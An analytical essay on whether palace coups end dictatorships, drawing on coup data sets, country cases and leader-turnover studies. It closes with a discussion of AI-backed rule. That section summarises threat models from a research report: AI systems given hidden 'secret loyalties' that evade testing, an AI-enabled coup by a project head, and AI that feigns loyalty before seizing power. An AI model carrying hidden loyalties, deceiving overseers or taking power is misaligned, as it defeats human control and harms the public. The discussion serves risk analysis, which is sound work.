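Djuve and colleagues use Iran as an example. Geddes and colleagues treat the Shahs' monarchy as a single regime, but Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the 1953 coup that removed Mossadegh. They argue that an elected prime minister with real power governed before the coup and the Shah ruled personally after it, so the rules changed even though the monarchy survived. They also count a separate transitional regime for the weeks between the Shah's flight in January 1979 and the declaration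 of the Islamic Republic on 1 April.

Under the lower threshold, some of the 40 reshuffling coups would almost certainly become regime-change coups. A new general who abolished the council that had chosen his predecessor, for example, might have changed the rules enough. If ten of the 40 moved across, the reshuffling share would fall from 51 to 38 per cent, and if 20 did, it would fall to 26 per cent. (These are illustrations, not a recount.)

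Such a shift would not make any country freer. The 1953 coup counts as the end of a regime in only one of the two data sets, but in both, Iran was a dictatorship afterward. The lower threshold raises the share of coups that end a regime and lowers the share of regime ends that lead to democracy.

The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) uses a very different test. It marks coups that led to an "adverse regime change", meaning a fall of at least six points in a country's Polity score or a near-total collapse of central authority. This test picks out coups that made a country much less democratic, and it would exclude most coups in which one dictator replaced another.

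### Why insiders often keep the regime

The simplest reason is that insiders owe their positions to the existing rules. A defence minister who becomes president can leave other ministers, generals and governors in their posts. If he abolished the ruling party or opened the government to excluded groups, many of the people who helped him would lose their jobs, and he might have to fight them.

He also inherits an army with a chain of command, a police force with informers and files, and a treasury that collects taxes. A new regime has to win control of these institutions or build its own when its leaders are most vulnerable to another coup.

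Continuity also makes a coup easier to carry out. Plotters need other officers to join them or at least stand aside, which officers are more likely to do if their own positions are safe. In Haiti in 1989, four officers kidnapped the ruler, General Prosper Avril, and planned to deport him, but presidential guards rescued him at the airport. The coup collapsed when Major General Hérard Abraham, whom the plotters had asked to become president, refused. Aksoy and colleagues classify the attempt as a failed reshuffle.

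Fear of reprisals is another motive. Some indirect evidence for it is that most fallen dictators face greater danger when the regime falls too. Geddes and colleagues found the largest difference among monarchs, whose risk was lower by nearly half if the monarchy survived. Military rulers were the exception to the pattern.

These figures describe ousted rulers, but a ruler's associates decide whether to keep the regime. The danger to them probably follows a similar pattern, since a new ruling group has reason to fear the old group's ministers and generals as well as its leader. However, a general who leads a successful coup is in a different position from the ruler he overthrows, and the data don't measure his risk.

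The results also depend on what replaces the regime. Geddes and colleagues compared how often leaders escaped exile, prison and death when a new autocracy replaced their regime and when a democracy did.

| Type of regime that fell | Leader escaped punishment when a new autocracy followed | Leader escaped punishment when democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
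| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

Insiders who fear punishment therefore have more reason to avoid a rival dictatorship than to avoid democracy. Among leaders of dominant-party regimes, 80 per cent of those who lost power to a democracy escaped punishment, compared with 63 per cent of all who lost office. Part of the difference may be due to negotiated transitions, in which leaders can demand guarantees before they leave. Geddes and colleagues suggest that personalist rulers remain at risk even under democracy because they leave behind no strong party or professional army to enforce such guarantees.

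Insiders can also benefit from ending the regime. In Burma in 1988, the ruling party had become a liability, and the generals could abandon it while keeping the army in power. An officer whose ethnic group is excluded from the leadership under the existing rules may be unable to rule without changing them. Insiders therefore tend to preserve whatever protects their own power, which may be the whole regime or only the institution they command.

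### Zimbabwe in 2017

Zimbabwe's army took control of the capital in November 2017, shortly after President Robert Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa. The ruling party, ZANU-PF, removed Mugabe as its leader, and he resigned when parliament began to impeach him. Mnangagwa became president, and ZANU-PF stayed in power.

Mugabe's removal is a reshuffling coup under the decision rule. Soldiers moved against the actual ruler, he lost power within days, and his successor came from his inner circle. The generals denied staging a coup, but the definition depends on what they did. A coder who gave more weight to Mugabe's formal resignation might not count the event as a coup, though it would still fit Svolik's broader category of removals by insiders.

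Whether the ruling group changed is also debatable. The coup defeated a faction around Mugabe's wife, Grace. General Constantino Chiwenga, who had led the army's intervention, became vice-president. If the military had gained a lasting veto over who could lead the party, a coder might conclude that the rules had changed. A coder could also point to ethnicity, since Mugabe and Mnangagwa came from different subgroups of the Shona majority. Aksoy and colleagues do consider divisions within large ethnic groups in some countries, such as those between tribes in Libya. In Zimbabwe, however, the party and its senior figures remained in power, which makes a reshuffle the more convincing classification.

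### Gabon in 2023

Officers of Gabon's presidential guard arrested President Ali Bongo on 30 August 2023, hours after the election commission declared him the winner of a third term. They named General Brice Oligui Nguema head of a transition, according to USIP's *What to Know About Gabon's Coup* (2023). Bongo had succeeded his father, Omar, and the family had ruled for 56 years.

The inner-circle test suggests that Gabon's coup was a reshuffle. In *Gabon coup Bongo's rule ended by failed promises and shifting alliances*, Ofoulhast-Othamot (2023) explains that Oligui had been Omar Bongo's last military aide. Ofoulhast-Othamot thought the coup looked more like a palace revolution than real political change. *Coup in Gabon, but Lacking Real Change* (2023), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, likewise concluded that power remained with the elite.

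The family test could give the opposite answer. Where a son has already succeeded his father, Aksoy and colleagues treat an attempt to rule without the leader's family as an attempted regime change. They wrote that guideline for failed coups, but the reasoning applies to Gabon if the regime's basic rule was that a Bongo must lead it. Ifri (2023), a French research institute, named Bongo's wife, Sylvia, and his son Noureddin as the main losers of the coup.

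TheCable's opinion article *Ali may be gone but the Bongo system survives in Gabon* describes Oligui as Ali Bongo's cousin and argues that power stayed in the clan. Whether the coup ended the regime or only replaced its leader may therefore depend on whether the ruling family is defined to include cousins.

The formal changes after the coup don't settle whether the regime ended, because a new charter ends a regime only if it changes who can actually rule. The junta annulled the election and dissolved the country's institutions, and the Institute for Security Studies' *Gabon and the role of political transitions in preventing coups* treats the new Transition Charter as a key part of a changing political environment. Oligui won a presidential election in April 2025, but under the coding rules an incumbent's victory doesn't end a regime either. On balance, the evidence favours a reshuffle, though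 with more doubt than in Zimbabwe.

### Guinea-Bissau in 2025

On 26 November 2025, three days after a presidential election and before officials announced the result, officers in Guinea-Bissau declared that they had deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló. General Horta N'Tam, the army chief of staff, took office the next day as head of a one-year transition.

The Cline Center at the University of Illinois maintains a list of more than 1,100 coups, attempted coups and coup conspiracies since 1945. The list's 10 February 2026 release mislabelled the entry with this coup's country code and date as a conspiracy, and the centre issued a correction a week later.

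Opposition politicians accused Embaló of staging the coup to avoid an election defeat. Under Aksoy and colleagues' test, a coup attempt counts as staged only if opponents make such an accusation and the only evidence of a coup comes from the ruler. This case does not meet the second condition, because the officers made their own announcement and took power. But the test is meant for attempts that leave the ruler in office, so it cannot rule out an arrangement between Embaló and the officers who replaced him.

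If the coup was genuine, it looks like a reshuffle, because N'Tam held a senior position under Embaló and chose Embaló's former finance minister, Ilídio Vieira Té, as prime minister. A coder who thought power had passed from a civilian presidency to the army as an institution would instead record a regime change.

Before choosing between the two categories, coders would have to decide whether Guinea-Bissau was a dictatorship when the coup happened. Embaló first took office after a competitive election, but he dissolved the opposition-led parliament in December 2023 and governed without it. If his rule had already become autocratic, the coup belongs in one of the two categories. Otherwise, it overthrew a democracy and began a new autocratic spell.

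## Whether a new leader later loosens the regime

A reshuffling coup initially leaves the regime in place, but over years in power the new leader may change it more than his backers expected. Spain shows that early continuity can be misleading. Francisco Franco ruled from 1939 until he died of old age in 1975, and the officials he had appointed stayed in office. Only a few years later, Spain had one of the highest democracy scores in the world.

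A change of leader could later hasten the regime's fall by making it less stable, reduce repression while the same group stays in power, or help bring democracy. These effects don't always occur together. An unstable regime may fall to a harsher one, and a milder regime may last longer because fewer people want to overthrow it.

### Stability

Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, asked whether the way a dictator takes power predicts how he will lose it. They studied 773 people who took over non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016 and held power for at least a week. More than half came to power by regular means, such as inheritance or selection by a ruling party. Sudduth and Bell sort most of the others into two groups:

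- Irregular replacement means that a new leader's supporters overthrow the whole regime by force, through a regime-change coup, a rebellion or a protest movement.
- Irregular reorganisation means that the leader changes in an irregular way but the regime stays largely intact. Either insiders carry out a reshuffling coup, or the regime hurriedly picks a successor during a crisis, as Egypt's did when Mubarak followed Sadat.

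Sudduth and Bell count 95 leaders who took power through reshuffling coups and 108 who did so through regime-change coups. Reshuffles therefore make up 47 per cent of the total, close to the 51 per cent in Aksoy and colleagues' list, even though Sudduth and Bell also include coups that overthrew democracies.

In their theory, rivals judge a leader's support by how he rose to power. Every dictator claims strong support, and few rivals can check the claim. A leader who has just defeated an entire government has shown that many people will take risks for him, while a general who has pushed aside a colleague has shown only that he can win among insiders. The quarrel may also have revealed to everyone else that the regime is divided.

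The results broadly fit the theory. Sudduth and Bell estimate that leaders who entered by replacement were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who entered by reorganisation. This advantage applied to challenges from outside the ruling coalition, but was no longer statistically significant after about eight years. Entering by replacement gave no clear early protection against assassins, foreign powers or the leader's own colleagues.

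The category that includes reshuffling coups also includes leaders whom a regime chose in a crisis. Those leaders were much more likely than regular successors to fall to outside challengers, but Sudduth and Bell find no such difference for leaders who entered through reshuffling coups. Much of the category's fragility therefore seems to come from regimes that already faced a revolt when they changed leaders.

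A separate test looks only at coups. Leaders who entered through a reshuffling coup were about as likely to fall to a regime-change coup as leaders who entered without any coup, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about a third to four times the odds. Their odds of falling to another reshuffling coup were a little more than twice as high. Political scientists have long described a "coup trap", in which one coup makes the next more likely. In these data, the trap consists of successive reshuffling coups.

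Bolivia is an extreme example of a country changing rulers repeatedly without leaving dictatorship. In Sudduth and Bell's appendix, five rulers in a row took power there through reshuffling coups between September 1969 and November 1978. Geddes and colleagues instead count two of those changes, in 1969 and 1971, as the start of new regimes, but those regimes were also dictatorships.

About 60 per cent of leaders who entered by coup, civil war or protest were still in power three years later, which is not significantly different from the rate for leaders who entered by constitutional means. If their risk of losing power were constant, it would be about 16 per cent a year. The 60 per cent figure pools coups that reshuffle the leadership with much more sweeping changes, so it is weak evidence about palace coups alone.

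The evidence on stability therefore only weakly supports the idea that a reshuffle starts a regime's decline. Although the new leader is in more danger from his colleagues, nobody has shown that the regime becomes more vulnerable to its opponents.

Geddes and colleagues find that leadership changes can lead to the collapse of a regime, and that the way a failing regime ends depends on how widely its leaders share power. Juntas usually negotiate a peaceful transition to democracy. Civilian dictatorships with collective leadership do so less often, and dictatorships built around one man often fight to the end. A coup might therefore improve the prospects for an eventual settlement if it replaced a strongman with officers who had to consult one another, but not if it installed another strongman. This is an inference from differences between regimes, because Geddes and colleagues did not compare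 the same regimes before and after a coup.

### Repression and the case of Khrushchev

The Soviet Union after Joseph Stalin is the best-known case of a dictatorship that became much less violent under the same party. When Stalin died in March 1953, his associates divided his offices among themselves. Within weeks they announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. In June they arrested Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security police, and had him shot in December. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, denounced Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the party congress in February 1956.

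The change also affected how the leaders treated one another. In June 1957 a majority of the party's top committee tried to remove Khrushchev, but the larger Central Committee backed him. Stalin would probably have had the losers shot, but Khrushchev sent one of them, Vyacheslav Molotov, to Mongolia as ambassador. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, he retired on a pension and lived for nearly seven more years.

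None of this loosened the party's hold on power. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, and soldiers shot striking workers in Novocherkassk in 1962. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev, ruled for 18 years with no net change in the country's democracy score. Terror on Stalin's scale did not return, even after Khrushchev lost power. That was an enormous gain for the people who left the camps, but the country had not escaped unchecked rule by a small group.

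The case supports the objection only indirectly, because the change followed Stalin's natural death, not an insider coup. His associates also had their own reasons to end the terror, which had killed many senior officials and might have killed them next. A ruling group may agree to stop killing its members without agreeing to share power with outsiders.

A new leader can also be worse than the old one. Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, used the Polity scores described earlier to measure how often leaders changed their countries' political institutions. Dictators were most likely to change them, in either direction, when they were new to office. With each further year in office, the odds of a move towards democracy fell by about 5 per cent, and the odds of a move away from it by about 11 per cent.

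Treisman describes the downward moves as increases in repression, but Polity scores measure how leaders take office, what limits their power and how openly people can compete for it. They do not measure arrests or killings, so a country could empty its prison camps without its score rising.

### What assassinations reveal

Democracy sometimes follows a dictator's fall, but that does not prove the fall caused it. Dictators often lose office because their regimes are already weakening. A regime close to collapse might have democratised even if its leader had stayed in power. A fair test would compare dictatorships that differed only in whether they lost their leader.

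Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, came close to such a test by studying assassination attempts. They searched newspaper archives for attacks on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. For their main analysis, they kept the 251 "serious" attempts, in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and compared countries where the leader died with countries where the leader survived.

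Luck often decides whether an assassination attempt succeeds. In 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before the explosion of a bomb that would probably have killed him, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying. In 1976 a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed bystanders. Successful and failed attempts both took place in countries where someone was prepared to kill the leader, so the failed attempts show roughly what would have happened if the assassinated leaders had survived.

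Jones and Olken checked whether the two groups were similar beforehand by comparing eight characteristics, including democracy, war, and the leader's age and time in office. Only population differed significantly, and with eight comparisons one such result could easily arise by chance. Bombs kill their targets much less often than guns do, so the main estimates also adjust for the weapon.

| Outcome after an attack on an autocrat | Difference when the leader died |
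|---|---|
| Transition to democracy by the following year | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Country democratic ten years later | 19 points more likely |
| Share of lawful leadership changes over the next 20 years | 19 points higher |

The effect on democracy was much weaker after 20 years. Killing a democratic leader made no detectable difference to a country's institutions.

These are large effects, and they count against the view that leaders are interchangeable. But "democracy" here means any country with a Polity score above zero, which is a low bar. The last row of the table counts changes of leader that followed established rules, which is not a measure of democracy. A politburo that chose its next chairman in the usual way would qualify.

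The estimates also combine two possible effects. Killing a leader may open a country up, while a failed attack may provoke a crackdown. To separate them, Jones and Olken compared years with attacks to similar years without any. Most of the difference came from successful assassinations, and failed attempts had a small effect in the opposite direction. Three-quarters of attempts fail, so an attack whose outcome is still unknown raises the chance of democracy by only about 3 percentage points. They consider this analysis more speculative because attacks themselves do not happen at random.

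Jones and Olken deliberately left coups out, which is the greatest difficulty in applying their findings to palace coups. An assassin usually doesn't take the leader's place, but the people who remove a leader in a reshuffling coup also choose his successor, normally someone who will protect their positions. Even an assassination may change little if the inner circle can agree on a successor. Sadat is among the 59 leaders killed, and his regime lasted another 30 years.

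Jones and Olken also found that leaders' natural and accidental deaths made institutional change more likely, but by much less, and only in extreme autocracies. This is consistent with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding that regimes usually survive a dictator's death in office.

### Income and the next leader

Treisman offers an explanation for why a new leader sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. Economists and political scientists have debated for decades whether rising incomes make countries democratic, and he finds that they do, but mainly after a dictator leaves. A country can grow richer and better educated under a dictator with little political change, and its institutions may catch up once he goes.

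He lists 21 dictators under whom average income rose above $6,000 a year, measured in 1990 international dollars. In 16 of the 21 cases, the country became more democratic in the decade after the leader left. The average gain was 8.1 points on Polity's 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 points for non-democracies in general. Spain's score fell by 14 points under Franco and rose by 17 in the decade after his death.

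A change of leader can do less by itself than the list suggests. Germany gained 19 points after Hitler because the Allies defeated and occupied it. Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, which also made large gains, replaced their long-serving leaders around the time the Soviet Union stopped defending communist governments in eastern Europe. Libya after King Idris and Saudi Arabia after King Faisal gained nothing, despite their oil wealth.

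Treisman's statistical tests are better evidence. He used data on leaders from 1875 to 2004 and compared each country with itself over time. Higher income predicted a move towards democracy only when a leader had recently left office. He was careful not to credit a change of leader with reforms that came before it.

He also examined departures that domestic politics was unlikely to have caused. Natural deaths are the clearest case because their timing is close to random. In the decade after such a death, countries with an income of $10,000 gained about four more Polity points than countries with an income of $1,000. In decades without a change of leader, income made no difference. In global recessions, too, richer countries liberalised more if the leader changed that year, but not reliably if the leader stayed in power.

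This result is compatible with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding that regimes often survived such deaths. Treisman looks ten years ahead and counts partial reforms, which a regime may survive. He also compares rich countries with poor ones, so his result can hold even if most dictators' deaths lead to no reform. In poor countries, he notes, one dictator usually replaces another.

Part of the explanation is selection. Reformers who hold fair elections often lose them, and others fall to coups, so the dictators who last for decades tend to be the ones who refuse to reform. In non-democracies, 58 per cent of leaders in their first year had a university degree, compared with 36 per cent of those in their thirtieth. In richer countries, leaders with degrees also liberalised more than those without. Replacing a long-serving dictator therefore creates another chance of getting a reformer, and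 richer countries have more potential leaders who might reform.

A palace coup may be a poor way to get a leader who loosens the regime. Treisman found the clearest effects after regular, peaceful changes of leader, and the next clearest after leaders died naturally. Violent removals sometimes led to reform, but they did not account for his results. Treisman (2020) offers a broader theory in which economic crises and military defeats can also trigger the effect of development, though a change of leader is the most general trigger. At middle incomes, the outcome also depends on how well citizens coordinate.

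### The dispute over coups and democracy

Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that most of the successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, but that after the Cold War, competitive elections followed most successful coups within five years. They attribute this change to international pressure, because the countries that depended most on Western aid held elections soonest.

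Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell (2016) studied the years from 1950 to 2008 in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* and argued that coups make democratisation more likely, especially in entrenched dictatorships with few other routes to it. New rulers need legitimacy, which elections can supply, and a failed coup may persuade a frightened ruler to offer reforms.

George Derpanopoulos, Erica Frantz, Barbara Geddes and colleagues (2016) disagreed in *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* They found that coups against dictatorships were followed by new dictatorships more often than by democracies, and that state violence against citizens increased. Michael Miller re-examined the question in the same journal and argued that their statistical choices had hidden a positive effect on democratisation. Derpanopoulos and colleagues published a reply defending their conclusion.

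Some of the disagreement is about what to compare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 per cent of dictatorships would become democracies over some period without a coup, and 10 per cent would with one. A coup would then make democracy five times as likely, but 90 per cent of coups would still lead to something else. Thyne and Powell ask whether coups make democracy more likely, while the warning from Derpanopoulos and colleagues is largely about how often coups lead to something else.

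Researchers also have to choose a comparison group. Countries with many coups differ from stable dictatorships in wealth, party strength and much else. Comparing a country with its own calmer years removes the lasting differences but leaves few transitions to learn from. In Jones and Olken's data, luck separates the assassination attempts that succeed from those that fail, and neither approach has a comparable source of chance variation.

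An election is also weaker evidence than a transfer of power. A study that counts elections after coups might record Gabon's 2025 election as a success, even though the coup leader won and his victory would not count as the end of a regime under the rules of Geddes and colleagues.

The debate is also mostly about coups in general, which makes it less useful for judging palace coups. When a coup leads quickly to civilian democracy, coders usually record it as a regime change rather than a reshuffle. An average for all coups therefore probably overstates how much a typical reshuffle loosens the regime.

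### Paraguay in 1989

Paraguay is the strongest counterexample. General Alfredo Stroessner had ruled since 1954 with the support of the army and the Colorado Party. In February 1989 General Andrés Rodríguez, a senior commander and close ally whose daughter had married Stroessner's son, overthrew him after a struggle between party factions.

Aksoy and colleagues classify Rodríguez's coup as a reshuffling coup, which fits their rule for cases where one officer replaces another. Yet Rodríguez let exiles return, eased restrictions on the press and legalised opposition parties. In May 1989 he won an election as the Colorado candidate with about three-quarters of the vote. Paraguay adopted a new constitution in 1992, and in 1993 he handed the presidency to an elected civilian, Juan Carlos Wasmosy.

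Sudduth and Bell instead recorded Rodríguez's entry as a regime-change coup. Their definition depends on whether the plotters significantly changed institutions, and his reforms plainly did. But the appendix is inconsistent, because it lists Stroessner's exit as a voluntary resignation.

The disagreement reflects how gradually the old order ended. At first, the 1989 coup only replaced General Stroessner with another general from his inner circle. The Colorado Party won again in 1993 and held the presidency until 2008. A coder who waited for the incumbents' defeat would therefore date the regime's end 19 years after the coup, even though most people who lived in Paraguay during the 1990s would have said that something had changed since Stroessner.

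Rodríguez's motives are hard to establish, but he had strong reasons to choose reform. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay had returned to civilian government in the 1980s, which left Paraguay isolated among its neighbours. The Cold War was ending, and dictators could no longer get much support from the United States by opposing communism. The Colorado Party had members across the country and could expect to win elections, so its leaders could open the political system without giving up power at once.

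That last point helps explain why an insider might loosen a regime. Rodríguez could allow competition because he and his party were likely to survive it. Burma's rulers in 1988 were in a weaker position. Their junta also promised an election after its coup, but the generals refused to hand over power when the opposition won in 1990.

### Conditions outside the ruling group

A reshuffling coup therefore leaves the dictatorship in place, but it can change the chance of a later escape from it. The effect depends heavily on the country. It was probably large in Paraguay, which had democratic neighbours and a party that could compete for votes. It may be close to zero in a poor dictatorship with a foreign protector and no organised opposition. A coup can also make a later escape less likely, because the new ruler may tighten the system.

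Most of the conditions that favour loosening depend on people outside the ruling group. Educated citizens can organise and demand a share in government. Foreign governments can withhold aid until a junta holds elections. Opposition parties can win those elections, and if the ruler cancels them, soldiers can refuse to fire on crowds. The new leader decides how to respond to these groups, but he needs their cooperation or consent.

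A forecaster who wants to include this effect should record a reshuffling coup as a change of leader in the year it happens, then check whether it changes the annual rate of escape in later years. The 13-point effect of killing an autocrat is unsuitable for that adjustment because the sample contains no coups and the survivors of a palace coup choose the successor. Historical estimates also may not apply to AI-backed rule, where a new leader might not need the people whose pressure made past rulers give way.

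## The argument that insider removals overstate the chance of escape

A ruler who relied on AI systems would have less reason to fear the public, but his own associates might still want his place. The argument that historical rates of removal by insiders would then overstate the chance of escape runs as follows:

1. AI-backed rule needs few human supporters, so popular revolt and mass refusal lose much of their force.
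2. Rivalry within the ruling group continues.
3. Forecasters may therefore treat the historical rate of removal by insiders as the yearly chance of escape.
4. Many of those removals left power concentrated.
5. Removals inside a group that ruled through AI would often do the same.

Conclusion: the annual rate of removal by insiders is higher than the annual rate of escape.

No single work appears to make this argument in full. It combines claims about AI from writers who mostly ask how someone might seize power or keep it forever with claims about removals from historical research on dictatorships.

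The conclusion also depends on how often escape comes from outside the ruling group. Suppose that insiders remove the ruler at an annual rate *i*, that a share *s* of those removals brings escape, and that escape happens by all other routes at a rate *o*. The total escape rate is then roughly *s* × *i* + *o*, which is lower than *i* only if *o* is less than (1 − *s*) × *i*. If, to use invented figures, the removal rate were 6 per cent and one removal in five led to escape, insiders would contribute 1.2 percentage points a year. The conclusion would hold unless revolts, foreign armies and everything else added at least 4.8 points. The argument therefore depends on revolt becoming less effective, because otherwise the other routes might make up the difference.

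### Ruling with few supporters

The fullest case that rulers could do without human supporters is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They first point out that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out decisions, and a large workforce produces the wealth, so power is spread through society. People in these jobs can also refuse orders they think are illegal or wrong.

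AI could remove this dependence step by step. During a military crisis, a head of state might insist that new AI-controlled weapons obey him as commander-in-chief. As robots replaced soldiers and AI systems replaced officials, fewer people could refuse his orders. Strikes would matter less because machines could do the strikers' work. He would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

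Forethought warns that a coup leader could later replace all his human supporters, including his closest allies, with loyal AI systems. Past dictators, by contrast, could purge individual allies but always needed others to take their places.

Money might have a similar effect. Governments that depend on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens, a problem known as the resource curse. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that a government could likewise draw its revenue from AI companies and lose its economic reason to keep citizens prosperous. *How to make the future better*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the extreme case, in which AI can do all human work and the military and the whole economy could in principle be aligned to one person.

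Forethought's "in principle" claim is about AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, including systems that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought also says that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because lawmakers, officers and the public will press for systems that follow the law. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup. Governments could buy military systems from several suppliers and require several officials to approve major orders.

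If those safeguards outlasted a seizure of power, the ruler would still face refusal, but from AI systems and the officials who share control of them. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to power, but they expect some to be hard to remove, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces technically.

*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, another LessWrong post, points out that other actors could also use AI to monitor a leader who was consolidating power and to coordinate against him. This is a good objection while AI-backed rule is being built, but it is weaker once a small group controls the most capable systems and decides who else may use them. Popular revolt might therefore remain about as effective during the transition as it was in the past.

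### The rivalry that remains

A small group that shared control of the AI systems would have familiar reasons to quarrel. If four people had to jointly approve any order to use force, each could block the others, and each would have reason to worry that the other three would find a way to exclude him. This resembles Svolik's contested autocracy, in which allies can check a ruler because they are strong enough to remove him.

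Khrushchev's fall shows that such allies may act early. Deutscher (1965), writing soon after the event, found it remarkable that the Central Committee reacted so strongly to a leader whose ambition to rule alone was mild by Moscow's standards. The ruling group refused to accept one-man rule, although political scientists had claimed that any ruling bureaucracy prefers one leader to a committee. Its members could enforce their refusal because their votes and offices still gave them power.

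A minister under a ruler with sole control of the AI systems might have no comparable power. Even if he hated the ruler and every colleague agreed with him, he might command no troops or officials. Some rulers have come close to such security without AI. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* gives Stalin, Mao and arguably Xi Jinping as examples of leaders whom nobody else could realistically displace.

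Even then, the leader would need people to build and maintain the systems, at least at first, and they could threaten him because they may be able to change whom the systems obey. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalty" for an AI system that appears to serve an institution while working for someone else.

In one of the report's imagined scenarios, Nathan Reeves heads a centralised American AI project. He replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later generation of AI. The armed forces adopt these systems after testing fails to detect the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

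That scenario begins in a democracy, but the same method could work against a dictator who relied on systems someone else had trained. Reeves is an insider in the broad sense, a servant of the state with no formal right to decide policy. His coup leaves power more concentrated than before.

Hacking is another possibility, especially if a few officials have much better cyber tools than everyone else. Rivals might also wait for the ruler to age and then compete over the succession, though a struggle after a natural death would not count as a removal.

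The AI systems themselves could also remove the ruler. Davidson and his co-authors consider a ruler who takes power using AI that only pretends to share his aims. His coup might succeed until the systems seized power from him. He would then lose office without anyone else gaining freedom.

If sole control did shut out every human rival, insiders would remove rulers less often than they did in the past. The second premise would then fail, but the historical removal rate would be an even worse guide to escape, because it would overstate removals too. AI could also make removals more frequent. If a stolen credential were enough to take over an army, coups might become easier than ever, and the historical rate would underestimate how often rulers change. The historical rate therefore needs two corrections, one for how AI changes the frequency of removals and another for the share of removals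 that lead to escape.

### How writers count the ways out

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian government could last. Totalitarian governments are dictatorships that try to make the whole population subservient to the state. The extracts he published in 2005 on Econlib, an economics website, begin with the reassuring fact that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume relatively normal lives. Military defeat ended Hitler's rule after less than thirteen years.

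Caplan dates the end of the Soviet regime to 1991, not to Stalin's death. But he asks when totalitarianism ends, and a dictatorship can stop being totalitarian without giving up power. China is on his list because life there became freer under Deng, yet the same party still governs. Anyone using his examples to estimate the average time to escape would have to leave China out or count it as a case where escape has not yet happened.

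Caplan does think successors matter a great deal, but he argues that rulers face a dilemma in choosing them. A totalitarian state lasts longer if its future leaders stay committed to the system, but closing the country off to protect their commitment makes it fall behind freer countries. If future leaders are allowed to learn from those countries, they may stop believing in the system. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to compete with.

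80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by Stephen Clare for an organisation that gives career advice, groups the causes of past collapses into three forces:

- External competition covers wars and pressure from other states. Clare's examples include Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia.
- Internal resistance comes from competing political groups or from the public.
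- The succession problem is that a regime sometimes liberalises or collapses after an especially oppressive leader dies or steps down.

Clare then explains how AI might weaken each force. A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or threaten them into obedience. Surveillance and reliable lie detection could expose a resistance movement before it grew. An AI system could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death.

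These categories describe threats to a totalitarian regime and were not designed to measure the chance of escape. Vietnam's army ended the Khmer Rouge regime in 1979, but a communist government under Vietnamese protection replaced it. Internal resistance is an even broader category, because it covers both a general who wants the dictator's job and a crowd that wants elections. Both may threaten the same leader, but escape is much less likely if the general succeeds.

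Foreign enemies and insiders can both contribute to a leader's fall. Clare puts Mussolini's Italy among the military defeats, but Mussolini lost office in July 1943 after the Fascist Grand Council voted against him and the king dismissed him. Allied troops had landed in Sicily two weeks earlier, which gave the insiders a pressing reason to act. Someone who counted the case only as a removal by insiders might expect an AI-backed ruler's colleagues to do the same even if the ruler had no foreign enemies left.

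The error would be clearest in a list of threats to regimes that included every dictator whose colleagues turned on him. Such a list might include Beria's arrest in 1953, Khrushchev's removal in 1964 and Mugabe's fall in 2017. The ruling party stayed in power each time, and Beria had not been the Soviet Union's sole leader.

Neither Caplan nor Clare makes this mistake with numbers. Clare measures how long regimes lasted, not how long leaders did, and neither writer uses an annual rate of insider removals to predict an escape from AI-backed rule. There is therefore little evidence that the mistake described in the third premise is common, though it is easy to make because figures on how leaders fall are striking and simple to find. Readers could easily mistake Svolik's figure of 68 per cent for removals by insiders for a statement about regimes.

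### Milder successors

The history supports the claim that many removals leave power concentrated. About half of the successful coups against dictatorships between 1970 and 2006 left the regime in place, and many of the others installed a new dictatorship. A critic could still object that this measures the outcome too soon. If each new dictator tends to be weaker or milder than the last, a removal might bring escape closer without causing it immediately.

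Caplan makes an argument of this kind in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, an Econlib commentary on Orwell. He writes that revolutions select for violent true believers who are willing to take great risks, while a stable dictatorship attracts cautious careerists, who far outnumber the believers after about two generations. In an earlier Econlib post (2010), he applied the idea to the Soviet Union and wrote that the regime fell because Mikhail Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to keep it. He thinks Stalin would have begun by killing active dissidents and would have held on to power.

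In *A Hard Act to Follow*, a podcast episode on authoritarian succession, Torigian (2023) offers some support for this argument from a closer study of the two largest communist states. The struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao both brought more reform-minded leaders to power, Khrushchev in the Soviet Union and Deng in China.

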